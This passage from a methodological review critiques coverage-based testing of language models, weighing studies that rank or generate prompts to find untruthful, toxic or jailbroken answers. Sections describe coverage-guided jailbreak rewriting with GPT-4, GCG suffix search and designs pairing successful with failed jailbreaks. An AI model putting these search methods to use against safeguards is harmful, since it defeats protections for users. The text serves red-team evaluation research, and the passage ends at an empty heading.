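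They compared their criteria with random choice and three rankings based on the model's uncertainty. If $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$, MaxP uses the largest probability, Margin uses the difference between the two largest, and DeepGini calculates

$$DeepGini = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give a margin of 0.1 and a DeepGini score of 0.58, while probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a margin of 0.85 and a score of 0.185. The first answer is less certain, so it should be tested first. These methods were a sensible choice, since *MetaSel* (2025) notes that DeepGini had already beaten coverage-based methods in earlier work. But they were designed for classifiers, which produce one set of probabilities per input. A language model produces a set for every token, and Xie and colleagues don't explain how they combined these sets.

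They report the mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE) of each ranking and say that lower is better, but they never identify the two quantities whose difference is the error. It can't be the difference between a model's accuracy on the selected prompts and its accuracy on all of them, because random choice scores around 0.84 on RealToxicityPrompts with Vicuna, and a random sample should estimate accuracy far better than that.

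The score more likely measures how far each selected answer is from a failure, averaged over the selection. On RealToxicityPrompts, the MAE and MSE are equal, as they are when every error is 0 or 1, for example with a judge that labels text safe or unsafe. A score of 0.84 would then mean that about 84% of the selected prompts did *not* produce toxic text. On the question datasets, the MSE is lower than the MAE, as it would be if GPT-judge's scores fell between 0 and 1. The rest of this discussion assumes this reading, which is an inference from the numbers.

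### Criteria that change sides

On TruthfulQA with LLaMA2-7B, the likelihood criterion KMLC had the best average score of all the methods, at 0.41 (lower is better). MaxP scored 0.51 and DeepGini 0.54. On TriviaQA with the same model, KMLC scored 0.71 and random choice about 0.6. A tester who chose KMLC because of the TruthfulQA result would have found fewer failures on TriviaQA than by picking prompts at random.

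With Vicuna, the pattern is reversed. These are approximate averages over the three budgets.

| Vicuna | Random | KSAC | FHNC | KMLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| NQ-Open | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

KMLC is now worse than random on TruthfulQA and better on TriviaQA. Chance is unlikely to explain this. If the pool was all 817 TruthfulQA questions, the top 15% is about 120 prompts, and the average score of a random selection that size would typically be within 0.05 of the pool's average. LLaMA2-7B's score differs from random by about 0.14. The likelihood range therefore seems to be related to failures, but whether a wide range means more failures or fewer depends on the model and the dataset. A tester needs judged answers to find out which is the case before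 the ranking is useful.

Xie and colleagues recommend starting with KSAC or FHNC. KSAC did well with LLaMA2-7B on NQ-Open, scoring about 0.52 against 0.63 for random choice (lower is better), but it never beat random choice on Vicuna. FHNC is the most convincing of the nine criteria on factual questions, with the best or joint-best average on all three question datasets for Vicuna, but it did far worse than random on toxicity. If the score counts answers that didn't fail, only about 5% of the prompts FHNC selected led to toxic text, compared with 16% of randomly chosen ones.

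Answer length could be one reason for the reversal. FHNC gives longer answers higher scores, and longer answers may be more often untruthful but less often toxic. Ranking prompts by answer length would test this, but Xie and colleagues didn't include that baseline.

The claim that their criteria usually beat existing methods is also weakened by the number of criteria tested. The comparison includes nine new criteria but only three uncertainty methods and random choice, so one of the nine would often come first even if all the methods were equally good. A fairer comparison would choose one criterion on some datasets and then test it on others.

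### How to score a ranking

Software testers have a standard measure for this, the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which is about ranking tests for neural networks, gives it for $N$ tests of which $M$ fail, where $TF_i$ is the position of the $i$-th failure in the ranking:

$$APFD = 1 - \frac{TF_1 + TF_2 + \dots + TF_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

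If two of ten tests fail, at positions 1 and 3, APFD is $1 - 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85$. If the failures are at positions 9 and 10, it is 0.10. A random order averages 0.5.

When a tester will stop after a fixed number of tests, the share of failures found by then is more relevant. Test-relative coverage (TRC), which despite its name doesn't involve neurons, divides the number of failures found by the most that the budget allowed. If $D_S$ is the set of selected tests, $F_S$ the failures among them and $F$ all the failures in the pool,

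$$TRC = \frac{|F_S|}{\min(|D_S|, |F|)}$$

Neither measure works well if nearly every attack succeeds. The best possible APFD is $1 - M/2N$ and the worst is $M/2N$. With 80% of the attacks succeeding, as for JailBreakV on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a perfect ranking would reach only 0.6 and the worst possible one would still get 0.4. A pool in which most attacks fail would be better for testing a ranking.

The tester also has to know which prompts make the model fail. To find out, the tester would run every prompt in the pool on the model and judge the answers, but withhold the results from the ranking method until it has ranked the prompts. Labels such as "attack prompt" can't replace this step.

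### Studies that count failures

In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) meet most of these conditions for language models that classify computer code. They tested 17 fine-tuned models on finding duplicated code, vulnerabilities and technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). For each model, they selected 200 tests with each of 13 strategies, counted the wrong answers, and repeated this 30 times.

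For vulnerabilities, random selection typically found about 77 failures, while the DeepEST strategy found about 95 when guided by the model's confidence or by DeepGini. Over all tasks and budgets, the best guides were Margin and confidence, which both come from output probabilities. Methods that measure how unusual an input's activations are compared with training data were less reliable for finding failures, although one did very well on some tasks.

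Asgari and colleagues separately measured how well the selected tests estimated a model's overall accuracy, and two of the activation-based methods did best. Strategies that spread the tests widely also gave accurate estimates, but they found hardly more failures than random selection. This may explain some of the optimism about coverage, since a varied test suite is good for estimating general performance but not necessarily for finding failures quickly.

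The study didn't test LeCov or neuron coverage. It left out measures based on attention heads because they require choices about layers and heads that don't carry over between kinds of model. It also left out generated text because the scores it uses are made for single labels.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested generated answers to harmful requests. A model gives different answers to the same prompt because it picks tokens at random, so a prompt that looks safe after a few tries may fail later. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times each on two models. They then ranked the prompts that had not failed and used a separate run of 150 answers per prompt to see which would fail.

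The ranking came from a classifier trained on the first five answers to other prompts, using only features of the prompt text. No intent appeared in both the training and test data. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts passed the first five tries, and 790 of those failed at least once in the longer run. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of these hidden failures, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. For Gemma 3n E4B, the top 10% contained 18.7%.

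They also tested simple baselines that a coverage ranking would need to beat. Putting the longest prompts first found 0.82 times as many hidden failures as random choice on Qwen, but 1.64 times as many on Gemma. Ranking prompts by their similarity in meaning to prompts that had already failed found 2.40 times as many as random choice on Qwen, nearly matching the classifier's 2.54.

That baseline favors prompts similar to known failures, while coverage favors prompts unlike those already in the suite. Which is better depends on how failures are distributed. If they cluster, prompts similar to a known failure are more likely to fail too, and a method that favors novelty will lead the tester away from them.

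*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) proposes running next the test whose text is farthest from those the model has already passed, ignoring the ones it failed. On 46 prompt templates for tasks such as logic and arithmetic, the best version of this method raised APFD, a measure of how early failures are found, by 7.24% on average over random order.

The results varied widely between tasks. On a 0 to 100 scale, this version scored 82.6 on a task about following directions, where random order scored 48.3. On a logic task, it scored only 35.6, where random order scored 49.9. So, like LeCov's criteria, novelty measured on the text alone can rank failing prompts early on one task and late on another. But it doesn't need access to the model's activations, and Yoon and colleagues used it on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

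The closest thing to a proper test of neuron coverage itself is an experiment by Wei and colleagues that ranked batches of successful and failed jailbreaks. A combination of neuron-level criteria scored 0.561, compared with about 0.5 for random order.

Zhou and colleagues' proposal needs the same test for single attack prompts ranked by NC gain, but nobody seems to have published one. It would require several answers per prompt, because one refusal doesn't show that an attack never works. The most informative comparison would be with DeepGini or Margin calculated from the probabilities for the first token of the answer. The model computes those probabilities when it processes the last prompt token, which is where Zhou and colleagues measure coverage, so both rankings would take about the same amount of compute.

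## Inputs that cause errors compared with harmless noise

Higher coverage from failure-causing inputs is evidence that coverage is linked to failure only if similar harmless inputs raise it less. Ren and colleagues tested this on language models with small changes to the input text, some of which made the model fail and some of which didn't. Both kinds raised coverage by nearly the same amount.

### Models, tasks and criteria

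The six models belong to three types. Encoder-only models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) read a whole text at once and are mostly used to label it. Decoder-only models (GPT-2 and Llama-2) predict the next token, as chat models do. T5 reads with an encoder and writes its answer with a decoder. The models range in size from 12 million parameters to 7 billion for Llama-2.

The researchers fine-tuned models on four classification tasks: sorting news by topic, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also used two generation tasks, translation and summarization. They repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds and averaged the results.

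The researchers computed coverage in eleven ways. They used NC at three thresholds, KMNC with three numbers of intervals, NLC, and a version of NLC they call NLC+, which updates the score only when it rises. The other three criteria are new here.

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) come from Ma and colleagues, who also devised KMNC. KMNC measures how much of a neuron's normal range the tests visit, whereas NBC and SNAC count the neurons that leave it. Let $low_n$ and $high_n$ be the lowest and highest outputs of neuron $n$ on the training data, $U(S)$ the set of neurons that go above $high_n$ on at least one input in $S$, and $L(S)$ the set that go below $low_n$. Then

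$$SNAC(S) = \frac{|U(S)|}{|N|}, \qquad NBC(S) = \frac{|U(S)| + |L(S)|}{2|N|}$$

If a test suite pushes three of four neurons above their training range and one below, SNAC is 3/4 and NBC is 4/8. Both criteria are based on the idea that faults may lie in behavior the training data never produced.

Causality-aware coverage (CC) counts connections between neurons rather than individual neurons. Zhenlan Ji argues in *DL_CC*, the criterion's code repository, that earlier criteria don't capture how one neuron influences later neurons. CC checks whether a test suite provides evidence that a change in neuron $x$ causes a change in neuron $y$ in a later layer.

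The difficulty is that $x$ and $y$ can vary together only because other neurons, $v_1$ to $v_k$, affect both. The method therefore weakens those neurons before testing the connection, and weakens most the ones that vary most with $x$:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{|cov(v_i,x)|}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}|cov(v_j,x)|}, \qquad v'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,v_i$$

If two such neurons have covariances of 3 and 1 with $x$, the method keeps 25% of the first neuron's output and 75% of the second's. It then recalculates $y$ and tests statistically whether the new value still depends on $x$. CC is the share of connections that pass. Ren and colleagues applied it to three layers of each model because earlier work found that three were enough. On the classification tasks, 5,000 ordinary inputs covered only 1.7% of these connections in Llama-2.

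### Typos that change the answer and typos that don't

For each classification task, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 test inputs that the model labeled correctly, with equal numbers from each class. They then made two altered sets of the same size.

The error set contains inputs altered by three attack programs, which change letters (DeepWordBug), words (TextFooler) or both (TextBugger) until the model's answer changes. The noise set contains similarly altered inputs that left the answer unchanged. In one example, a model correctly judges that two questions have different meanings. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't change its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" makes it judge that the questions have the same meaning.

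The study measured coverage for the original inputs alone, for the originals plus the noise set, and for the originals plus the error set. Both enlarged suites have 10,000 inputs, so size can't explain a difference in coverage between them.

The noise inputs are a good control but may not be perfect. An attack program keeps changing an input until the model fails, so its inputs may contain more changes than the noise inputs do. Ren and colleagues don't report how many changes each set contains, so some of the extra coverage from error-causing inputs could come from the additional changes.

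### How much errors add

Adding the error set raised almost every coverage score. On Llama-2's classification tasks, inputs from DeepWordBug raised NBC from 0.450 to 0.675 and NC at $T = 0.75$ from 0.371 to 0.417. Without a comparison with harmless noise, these increases don't show that coverage is good at finding errors.

The noise set changes that conclusion. The table shows the average rise in each score for each type of model, in percentage points. NLC and NLC+ aren't percentages, so their rises are in hundredths.

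| Criterion | Decoder: noise | Decoder: errors | Encoder: noise | Encoder: errors | Encoder-decoder: noise | Encoder-decoder: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, $T = 0.75$ | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 intervals | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| CC | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
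| NLC | −1.9 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| NLC+ | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Inputs that cause errors raised coverage more than harmless noise did in 22 of the 33 combinations of eleven settings and three model types, by the same amount in seven, and less in four. The average rise was 4.8 points for error-causing inputs and 4.6 for noise, so noise raised coverage about 95% as much.

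Ren and colleagues report an average difference of 0.32% in their abstract and 0.28% in their results, but the figures in their table average 0.23 points. The difference ranges from −0.9 points, for NBC on encoder-decoder models, to +2.2 points, for NC at $T = 0.75$ on decoder-only models.

NBC and SNAC rise by about 20 points for noise, but much of that may come from doubling the size of the suite. The 5,000 original inputs already pushed about 45% of Llama-2's neurons above their supposed maximum. The news task has 120,000 training inputs. If the maximums came from all of them and the test inputs are similar, 5,000 test inputs should exceed the maximum for only about 4% of neurons.

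If the ranges came from only 5,000 inputs, however, a test set of the same size should exceed the maximum for about half the neurons, close to what the researchers measured. This is plausible because they mention choosing samples of 1,000 and 5,000 inputs. Adding another 5,000 ordinary inputs to the test set, with no typos or errors, would then raise the expected share of neurons from one half to two thirds, or about 17 percentage points.

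### Significant but small

Ren and colleagues also drew five subsamples for each setting and ran paired t-tests to check whether inputs that cause errors consistently raised coverage more than noise did. They left out seven cases, saying that the original inputs had already saturated coverage. Of the other 26 cases, 16 were significant at the 5% level, far more than chance would produce.

A difference can be significant and still be tiny because the test compares its average size with how much it varies from run to run. With $\bar{d}$ for the average difference, $s$ for its standard deviation and $m$ for the number of runs, the test statistic is

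$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{m}}$$

Suppose that in five runs, inputs that cause errors raise coverage by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 points more than noise does. The average difference is half a point, with $t$ about 15.8 and a p-value far below 0.001. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be too small to be useful.

On decoder-only models, inputs that cause errors raised NBC by 22.1 points and harmless noise raised it by 21.6 (p = 0.020). At the average rate, about 120 more noise inputs would make up the half-point difference. A tester who saw NBC rise by 22 points could not tell whether the new inputs had exposed thousands of errors or none.

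The best evidence for coverage criteria comes from NC at $T = 0.75$ on decoder-only models, where error-causing inputs raised coverage by 4.1 points and harmless noise raised it by 1.9 (p = 0.002). This result deserves more weight than the overall average suggests, because chat models are decoder-only. Averaged over all eleven settings, error-causing inputs raised coverage more than noise did by 0.48 points for decoder-only models, 0.09 for encoder-only models and 0.12 for encoder-decoder models.

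But with the same threshold, errors added only 0.2 points more than noise for the other two model types. Ren and colleagues say the trends were nearly identical across models of different sizes, which fits most of their results but not this one. The experiment also measures groups of 5,000 inputs, so it doesn't show whether NC can pick out individual errors.

The p-values need some caution. Subsamples from the same pool probably overlap, which would make five runs look more independent than they are. The NBC result for encoder-decoder models is also inconsistent. Noise raised coverage more than errors did, yet the test of whether errors raised it more gave p = 0.064. A one-sided test should give a p-value above 0.5 when the average difference is in the opposite direction. Ren and colleagues treat 0.064 as nearly significant, but unless the test used different samples, the result can't support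 their hypothesis.

### The same control on images

Yuan and colleagues had run a similar control on image classifiers. They altered 1,000 test images with two attack methods, keeping the alterations small enough that the classifier's answers didn't change. They then measured how much these images increased coverage beyond that of the training data.

With the CW (Carlini and Wagner) attack, the 1,000 harmless images raised the NBC of a ResNet classifier by 3.33 points, whereas the 10,000 unaltered test images had added nothing. Attack images that fooled the classifier, made from 50,000 training images, raised it by 3.94 points, not much more than the harmless ones. With the PGD attack, the harmless images added nothing, while those that fooled the classifier added 13.83 points. How well NBC separates harmless changes from errors therefore depends on the kind of change.

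*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reached a similar result without this control. It found no coverage metric whose correlation with the number of faults was consistently significant across models, datasets and suite sizes.

Harmless noise may still be worth testing. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of an image-classification setup. Ordinary test images exposed 44 of the faulty versions, and copies of the images with harmless adversarial alterations exposed 46. Kim and colleagues argue that the altered images lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a later version of the model could go wrong. A coverage criterion that rises for these images could help a developer prepare for future versions, but it wouldn't help find inputs that make the current one fail.

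### Why NLC falls and NLC+ depends on order

NLC measures the spread of neuron outputs, so it can fall as a suite grows, and it did when Ren and colleagues added either set. For one neuron with $n$ earlier outputs, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, adding an output $x$ gives a new variance of

$$\sigma_{new}^2 = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{n}{(n+1)^2}\,(x-\mu)^2$$

The variance falls if $|x-\mu| < \sigma\sqrt{(n+1)/n}$. Ren and colleagues invert the fraction under the root, but with thousands of inputs it is almost exactly 1 either way, so in practice any output within one standard deviation of the mean lowers the variance.

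With few inputs, even an output outside the earlier range can lower the variance. Outputs of 0 and 10 have a variance of 25. Adding 11 lowers it to about 24.7, while adding 12 instead raises it to about 27.6.

The drop in NLC on Llama-2's classification tasks, from 0.180 to as low as 0.162, probably means that the altered inputs produce outputs that are less spread out than the originals do. Similarity to earlier inputs doesn't fully explain a drop for a whole set, because adding an exact copy of every original input would leave NLC unchanged.

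NLC+ avoids such drops by skipping any input that would lower the score, so the result depends on the order of the inputs. Order seems to have affected Ren and colleagues' scores, because adding DeepWordBug inputs lowered BERT's NLC+ from 0.672 to 0.655 on the classification tasks. The score could not have fallen if the program had processed the original inputs first, in the same order as before, and then the altered ones. It must have processed the enlarged suite in a different order.

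The order of the test inputs could easily hide any difference in score between inputs that cause errors and harmless noise. When Kim and colleagues shuffled their test images, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.84% for every image classifier. A 1% shift in Llama-2's score of 0.660 would be 0.0066, about as large as the biggest gap between errors and noise for NLC+ (0.007). None of the tests on NLC or NLC+ was significant. Testers using NLC+ should at least average its score over many input orders.

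### Spread and class balance

Coverage did better at measuring the variety of a suite. Ren and colleagues tested this by taking 10% of the original suite's inputs and filling the rest with slightly altered copies, which made a narrow suite of the same size. They made a larger narrow suite in the same way. They reasoned that a good criterion should score the original suite highest, followed by the larger narrow suite and then the smaller one.

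According to the paper's tables, the criteria ranked the suites correctly in 26 of 33 cases on the classification tasks and 18 of 22 on the generation tasks. That makes 44 of 55, although the text gives the total as 56. One of the 44 was counted by mistake, because T5's NLC+ was higher for the larger narrow suite (0.481) than for the original (0.479). NBC, SNAC and CC ranked the suites correctly every time. Most of the NC failures came from low thresholds, where even narrow suites cover nearly every neuron.

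Comparing the original suite with the larger narrow one is the more informative half of the test, because the original has fewer inputs and so can't score higher just by being larger. For example, NC at $T = 0.75$ on BERT was 0.830 for the original suite, 0.746 for the larger narrow suite and 0.657 for the smaller one. The other half, which compares the two narrow suites, mostly checks that adding inputs raises coverage. NLC often failed this half, with slightly higher coverage for the smaller suite than for the larger, but it was always far higher for the original suite than for either. Since the two narrow suites repeat the same few inputs, it isn't obvious that NLC was wrong.

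Yuan and colleagues, who devised this ranking, got nearly the opposite results on images. NLC ranked the suites correctly, and the older criteria often gave higher scores to noisy copies of 100 images than to 10,000 different images. On ResNet, the real images added 8.89 points to KMNC with 10 intervals, while the same number of noisy copies added 40.01. One likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues measured coverage added beyond the training data, which favors inputs unlike any in training, while Ren and colleagues measured each suite's coverage by itself.

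The ranking also assumes that altered copies are less varied, which Kim and colleagues dispute. They compared the distributions of neuron activations that different image suites produce. Noisy copies of 100 random images stayed close to the full test set, while copies of 100 images from a single cluster were about 200 times farther away. The choice of images to copy, as well as the measure of variety, therefore affects which suite counts as more varied.

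Class balance is a simpler test because it doesn't require assuming which copies are varied. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 inputs from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose from each set to the next in 30 of 33 cases. In two of the exceptions, BERT's NC was already almost 100%. In the third, NLC+ fell from 0.557 to 0.551 when the number of inputs from one class doubled.

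In these results, coverage generally differed more between inputs from one class and inputs from two than between errors and noise. On Llama-2, NBC was 32.7% for 5,000 inputs from one class and 45.0% for 5,000 from two, a difference of 12.3 points. The difference between errors and noise for decoder-only models was half a point. NC at $T = 0.75$ is again the exception, with differences of 2.4 points for the second class and 2.2 for errors.

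Coverage could therefore help a tester choose a balanced sample of inputs to label, as Ren and colleagues suggest. In a separate fuzzing experiment, coverage also helped them a little in producing new errors, mainly when they combined three criteria.

### From typos to jailbreaks

The experiment doesn't settle whether coverage distinguishes successful jailbreaks from failed ones. A jailbreak template can add hundreds of words, far more than the few letters a typo changes. A jailbroken chat model also writes an answer it would normally refuse to write, which is a larger change in behavior than a classifier picking the wrong label. That could change the activations more, so the coverage gap between successful and failed attacks might be wider for jailbreaks.

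The measurements would also work poorly for jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues cut inputs to 128 or 256 tokens, which would remove part of many jailbreak templates, and averaged each neuron's output over the remaining tokens. The newest model they tested was Llama-2, from 2023. They suggest that future work study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input.

Zhou and colleagues compared attack prompts with paraphrases, but this comparison can't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The missing test of harmless requests in jailbreak templates couldn't either. Wei and colleagues do include invalid jailbreak prompts as a control for their own criteria.

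The closest equivalent of Ren and colleagues' control would start with jailbreak prompts that a model refuses. A tester would make small changes to each prompt, such as replacing a word or reordering two rules, and sort the results by whether the model now complies. Each successful prompt would then have a failed counterpart with the same harmful request, template and number of changes, and nearly the same length.

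Sorting prompts into successful and failed ones would take several answers per prompt. A tester could count a prompt as successful if the model complies in most of 20 attempts and as failed if it never complies, and leave out the rest. This would separate the two groups clearly, but the task would be easier than ranking a realistic pool, which includes borderline prompts.

GCG could supply many of these pairs with little extra work. Its search changes the suffix a little at a time and tries many candidates before it finds one that works. The rejected candidates contain the same request and the same sort of gibberish as the successful one. A tester would need to save them, run them on the model and judge the answers.

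The next step would be to add equal numbers of successful and failed prompts to the same base suite and compare the coverage gains. If 500 failed prompts raised NC by 15% and 500 successful ones raised it by 15.3%, a tester couldn't use NC to find successful prompts. If the gains were 10% and 20%, NC might be useful.

Group totals could still be misleading, because a few successful prompts might account for most of the gain. The tester should also count how often a successful prompt adds more coverage than its failed partner, with ties counting as half. Chance would give 50%. With 5,000 pairs, a result of 52% could be statistically significant and still leave the tester checking almost as many prompts as before.

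## Using coverage to generate new test prompts

Coverage barely distinguishes errors from harmless noise in a finished test suite, but even a weak signal could help a search that uses it thousands of times. Three studies compared coverage-guided and unguided generation on language models, and all three found more failures with coverage. But in each study, something other than coverage could explain at least part of the gain, and none measured whether the extra failures were of new kinds.

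The designs differ most in what they count as a failure and in which prompts the generator alters next.

| Study | Models | What counts as a failure | Which prompts become parents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | a jailbreak that works | the rewrite that adds the most coverage | a random rewrite |
| Xie and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna | an untruthful or toxic answer | prompts that add coverage without failing | random prompts, and two versions of AutoDAN |
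| Ren and colleagues | fine-tuned models | a wrong label, or a worse translation or summary | inputs that add coverage without failing | random alteration |

In the designs of Xie and colleagues and Ren and colleagues, the program records a failing prompt as a finding and never alters it again. Any benefit from coverage must therefore come from prompts that haven't failed, as it does when fuzzing ordinary software. Zhou and colleagues allow working jailbreaks to be chosen for rewriting. If rewrites of a working jailbreak often work too, coverage could help just by picking out prompts that already work, but a tester who judges the answers anyway could pick those without measuring coverage.

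### Rewriting jailbreaks over five rounds

Zhou and colleagues started with five jailbreak prompts. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 wrote ten new versions of a prompt. The guided search began each later round with the version that had raised coverage the most, while the random search began with a version picked at random. Each search produced 250 prompts, which is consistent with rewriting each of the five original prompts separately, ten times per round.

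| Successful jailbreaks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided | 6 | 11 | 19 | 24 | 32 |
| Random | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

These may be separate counts for each round or running totals. The wording of the results suggests separate counts, in which case the guided search found 92 working jailbreaks (37% of its prompts) and the random search found 31 (12%). If they are running totals, the figures are 32 (13%) and 12 (5%).

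The results of the random search fit running totals better than separate counts. If they were separate counts, the success rate would have risen from 4% in round 1 to 24% in round 5, even though parents were picked at random. That could happen if GPT-4 tends to improve a prompt each time it rewrites it, but random selection alone gives no reason to expect it. If they were running totals, the five rounds would have added 2, 0, 4, 3 and 3 new successes, roughly the flat rate one would expect.

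Either way, coverage can't explain why the guided search was already ahead by 6 to 2 in round 1. Coverage has no influence until the search picks a parent for round 2, and the round 1 prompts are all rewrites of the original five. If both searches started from the same five prompts, as the description implies, they should differ only by chance in round 1.

Chance could easily explain the gap. With 50 independent prompts in each search, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 27% of the time. If so, the guided search then chose its next parents from a luckier batch and may have kept an advantage that coverage didn't create. Alternatively, the searches may have had different starting prompts, or round 1 may have included a selection step that Zhou and colleagues don't describe.

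If the figures are running totals, the later rounds give no evidence that guidance helped. The guided search succeeded with 6 of 50 prompts (12%) before coverage was used to choose prompts and with 26 of 200 (13%) afterward. The random search's success rate went from 4% to 5%. The gap between the two searches was about 8 percentage points both before and after guidance began.

Separate counts would be more favorable to coverage, since the guided search would then have succeeded with 86 of 200 prompts from round 2 onward and the random search with 29. The gap widens from 4 successes in round 1 to 20 in round 5, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but the ratio falls slightly, from 3:1 to 2.7:1. Both searches improved by a similar factor, as one would expect if GPT-4's rewriting caused most of the improvement and the guided search simply started ahead.

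The 200 prompts in the later rounds aren't independent trials. Ten rewrites of the same parent resemble each other, so one lucky choice of parent can produce many successes at once. With five lines per search, the comparison is closer to five trials against five. Zhou and colleagues don't report results for each line, so it's unclear whether guidance helped in most of them or only in one or two.

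The researchers also say they repeated key experiments more than three times and averaged the results, but they don't specify which ones. All ten counts here are whole numbers, but averages of four or more runs rarely are. The counts probably come from a single run, unless the researchers rounded them.

The researchers also don't explain how they decided that a jailbreak had worked, whether they tried each prompt more than once, or what base set they used to measure a rewrite's coverage gain. If the base set was the 1,500 ordinary prompts from their earlier experiments, the search would favor the rewrites least like everyday text. If it also included earlier rewrites, the search would favor variety among the jailbreaks.

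The comparison would be better if both searches shared the same 50 rewrites in round 1 and differed only in which of them become parents. Any gap in round 2 would then come from the choice of parents or from chance, and repeating the experiment with, say, 20 sets of starting prompts would show how large a gap chance produces. Adding a search that picks the longest rewrite each time would also help, since NC may partly reflect length.

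### LeCov's queue

Xie and colleagues used their nine LeCov criteria to guide a search for untruthful and toxic answers. The algorithm starts with a queue of seed prompts and repeats these steps until it has used up a fixed budget of tests:

1. Take the next prompt from the queue.
2. Alter it at random by replacing a word with a synonym, deleting or inserting a word, swapping two words or adding punctuation.
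3. Run the model on the altered prompt, recording its answer and internal activity.
4. If the answer is a failure, add the altered prompt to the list of findings.
5. If the answer isn't a failure but the prompt covers something new, put it in the queue.

The algorithm discards altered prompts that neither fail nor cover anything new. The same two models judge the answers as in the ranking experiment.

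The most useful baseline replaces the coverage check in step 5 with a random decision and keeps everything else the same, which tests whether coverage is a better reason to keep a prompt than chance. The other two baselines are versions of AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts over many generations. AutoDAN was built for jailbreaks, and Xie and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to factual questions.

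The measure is the test success rate, the share of test cases that cause a failure. On LLaMA2-7B, the rate averaged 76 for the LeCov criteria and 57 for the baselines across the four datasets. On Vicuna, the averages were 49 and 43. These figures are presumably percentages. The IHNC criterion, which counts neurons that cross a threshold at any step of the answer, had the highest rate in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

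These averages compare the mean of nine criteria with the mean of three baselines. The stronger version of AutoDAN generally did better than the other two baselines, so LeCov's lead over the best existing method is probably smaller than 19 and 6 points. On NQ-Open with LLaMA2-7B, for example, IHNC reached 86, the two versions of AutoDAN 70 and 66, and random choice 60. IHNC was the best of the nine criteria there, so its lead looks larger than a criterion chosen in advance would show.

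#### How many prompts the search keeps

The random baseline is only fair if it keeps about as many prompts as the coverage-guided search does. Each step of the algorithm takes one prompt out of the queue and puts at most one back. Each seed therefore starts a single line of altered prompts, which ends when a prompt either fails or doesn't return to the queue. Suppose each altered prompt fails with probability $f$, and the search keeps a prompt that hasn't failed with probability $q$. The probability that a line ends in a failure is then

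$$P = \frac{f}{1-(1-f)\,q}$$

If 40% of altered prompts fail ($f = 0.4$), a search that keeps half of the prompts that don't fail would find a failure for 57% of its seeds, and one that keeps 80% would find a failure for 77%. Coverage plays no part in this calculation. The search that keeps more prompts does better because it gets more attempts per seed.

This matters only if the success rate is measured as a share of seeds. If it is a share of all altered prompts, keeping more of them wouldn't raise it in this way. Xie and colleagues don't say which they used, how many seeds they started with or how often the random baseline kept a prompt.

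The program used in the experiments may also differ from the published algorithm. Another experiment generated 1,000 prompts from 100 seeds with a similar queue. If 40% of altered prompts fail, each seed yields at most 2.5 prompts on average, so 100 seeds would run out after about 250. The program may therefore return parent prompts to the queue.

IHNC's success is some evidence against this explanation. In the earlier test of variety, 1,000 prompts brought IHNC on LLaMA2-7B to between 0.91 and 1.00, so a search guided by it should soon run out of new neurons and keep few prompts. If success depended only on keeping more prompts, IHNC should have done badly. But a short search might end before it runs out of new neurons. Comparing the number of prompts each method kept would settle the question.

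#### Altered questions and wrong answers

Some of the failures may also come from the alterations rather than the model. Ren and colleagues left word swaps out of their generator because swaps can change what a sentence means, as when "I saw a man with a telescope" becomes "I saw a telescope with a man". Xie and colleagues included swaps, random deletions and random insertions. Deleting a question's key word may leave it with no correct answer, and a judge could then count any reply as untruthful.

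All the queue-based searches have this problem, though perhaps not equally. Prompts kept for several rounds accumulate alterations, and a coverage criterion may favor the most garbled versions because they differ most from the prompts already in the queue. Human readers could check, for example, 100 failures from each method to see how many involve a question that still makes sense.

The model may also have failed on some seeds before they were altered. If the scores in the ranking experiment measure what they seem to, LLaMA2-7B answered roughly 37% of the unaltered NQ-Open questions untruthfully. The algorithm doesn't test the seeds themselves, so a prompt can count as a new finding even if the original question would have produced the same false answer.

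### Ten thousand altered inputs

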